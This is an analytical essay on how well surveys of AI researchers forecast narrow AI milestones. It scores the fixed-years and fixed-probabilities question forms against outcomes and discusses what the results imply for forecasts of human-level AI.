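The score of 0.21 is barely better than the 0.215 that a forecaster would have scored on the same gradings by giving every milestone a 30% chance. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability the respondents had named, which he thought unfair to them, but interpolating between their answers gives 0.22, which is no better. The respondents were about right on how many milestones would be reached, but their opinions about which ones barely improved the score.

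The researchers' forecasts for particular milestones were better than randomly swapped ones, but no better than giving every milestone the overall rate. Levermore saw more skill than this because he compared the forecasts with a single random swap among the milestones, which scored 0.31. The average over all possible swaps is about 0.27.

Neither grading compares the two question forms. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years answers was still three years away. Alexander doesn't say which form his dates come from, but they match the fixed-probabilities medians almost exactly. As far as published work shows, no one has scored the forecasts for these milestones from the half of the 2016 respondents who were given the fixed-years form.

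The closest available comparison is a test in which Levermore made all the waits 1.5 times longer, a little more than the difference between the forms in 2016. The score worsened from 0.21 to 0.27, but about half of that increase comes from rounding, which weakens the result as evidence against the later dates of the fixed-years form. Lengthening the waits pushes many 10% points past the cutoff, and those forecasts then count as 0%. Counting them as 10% instead gives a score of 0.24. Shortening the waits by the same factor also worsened the score, to 0.29.

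### Both forms at the ten-year mark

The published medians let us score both forms at ten years, whichever milestones a judge accepts. The fixed-probabilities medians give a higher chance for 22 of the 32 milestones, a lower one for 4 and the same for 6. Where the two forms differ, the one with the higher chance scores better if the milestone was feasible by mid-2026 and worse if it wasn't.

| Milestones counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Number | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
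|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that both graders accepted in 2023 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Those ten, plus the history essay, phone banking, recognizing an object after one example, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Those ten, plus the history essay, StarCraft, translation, learning a language from subtitled films, reading aloud, a hit song and an imitation Taylor Swift song | 17 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
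| All of them | 32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first row assumes that nothing on the list became feasible after February 2023, and the last assumes that everything did, so the truth almost certainly lies between them. The middle rows are only examples, but they show how easily the result can reverse. Fixed probabilities do slightly better than the other form with 14 milestones met but worse with 17, because the result depends on which milestones those are. In the 14-milestone case, both forms do slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

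The outcome depends most on the milestones where the two groups disagreed widely and at most one of the two graders had accepted that AI could do the task.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years, fixed years | Chance within ten years, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 40% | 90% |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 40% | 90% |
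| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 10% | 55% |
| Write a high school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | 65% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | 90% |

These milestones are hard to judge. Developers have little reason to limit a Go program to the number of games a person plays, so a lack of public success may mean only that nobody has tried. The phone banking milestone requires an AI to do the job "without annoying customers more than humans", and two honest judges could disagree about whether it does. For a fair comparison, judges would need to grade each milestone before learning which question form each grade would favor.

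Judging which question form came closer to events would also require individual responses, not just medians. Only 24 to 52 people answered about each milestone, with both forms combined, so another sample could have given noticeably different medians. With individual responses, an analyst could score each person and compare the average scores of the two randomly assigned halves. To find the margin of error, she would have to resample the milestones as well as the people, because everyone is scored against the same outcomes.

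AI Impacts offers a dataset of anonymized responses for this kind of work. The later waves are harder to use because their earliest fixed-years answers can't be checked until 2032 and 2033. Until then, an analyst would have to estimate those respondents' forecasts for earlier years from fitted curves, and the estimates would depend on the choice of curve.

### Early dates look good when progress is fast

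Suppose a careful grading in 2026 favored fixed probabilities. That form mostly gives earlier dates, and so would any method biased in that direction, including halving the number of years in every answer. If AI had progressed twice as fast as a well-informed person should have expected in 2016, the halved answers would be the most accurate. Halving answers again for the next decade would make sense only if progress were about to beat expectations by the same margin.

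The surveys have already produced one reversal like this. In 2016, the respondents' dates for the narrow milestones seemed about right to Alexander, who counted six as too early and six as too late. The 2022 respondents often named similar numbers of years, but by his grading nine milestones had already happened or happened within months. All nine came before the median date, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that soon. Both waves used the same form of question, so the form can't explain why the 2016 group looks so much better.

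The 32 milestones are also not independent of one another, and may provide only a handful of separate results, most of them about a single surprise in language models. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT alone with meeting five milestones. If the technology behind it had arrived five years later, all five would probably have been late, and the fixed-years answers would look more accurate.

Forecasts of early dates can be wrong even when AI is progressing quickly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reviews the near-term forecasts in a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario predicted that AI's score on a test of software engineering would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. So if the fixed-probability form, which produces earlier dates, came closer to events on the 2016 list, that would still be some evidence in its favor.

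We don't know how far this evidence applies to HLMI. Levermore warns that accuracy on near milestones may not predict accuracy on distant ones, and says he found no evidence either way. AI Impacts adds that it's unclear whether people's answers about narrow tasks more closely resemble their answers about HLMI or those about occupations. If they resemble the answers about HLMI, accurate forecasts for laundry and poker would be weak evidence about the date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

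A decent record on near-term questions is compatible with very different dates for human-level AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many narrow milestones would be reached by early 2023, but their pooled date for HLMI was 2061. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the later survey used an easier definition, limited to cognitive tasks. That probably accounts for only part of the 31-year difference.

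A direct test on HLMI is a long way off. In the 2023 wave, the median chance of HLMI by 2043 was 30% on the fixed-years form, while the median respondent on the other form named 2043 as the 50% year. The fixed-years form will have a squared error of 0.49 if HLMI arrives by then and 0.09 if it doesn't, compared with 0.25 for the other form in either case. The difference is clear, but it rests on one event. Even if 30% were exactly the right probability, there would be a 30% chance that the less accurate form got the better score.
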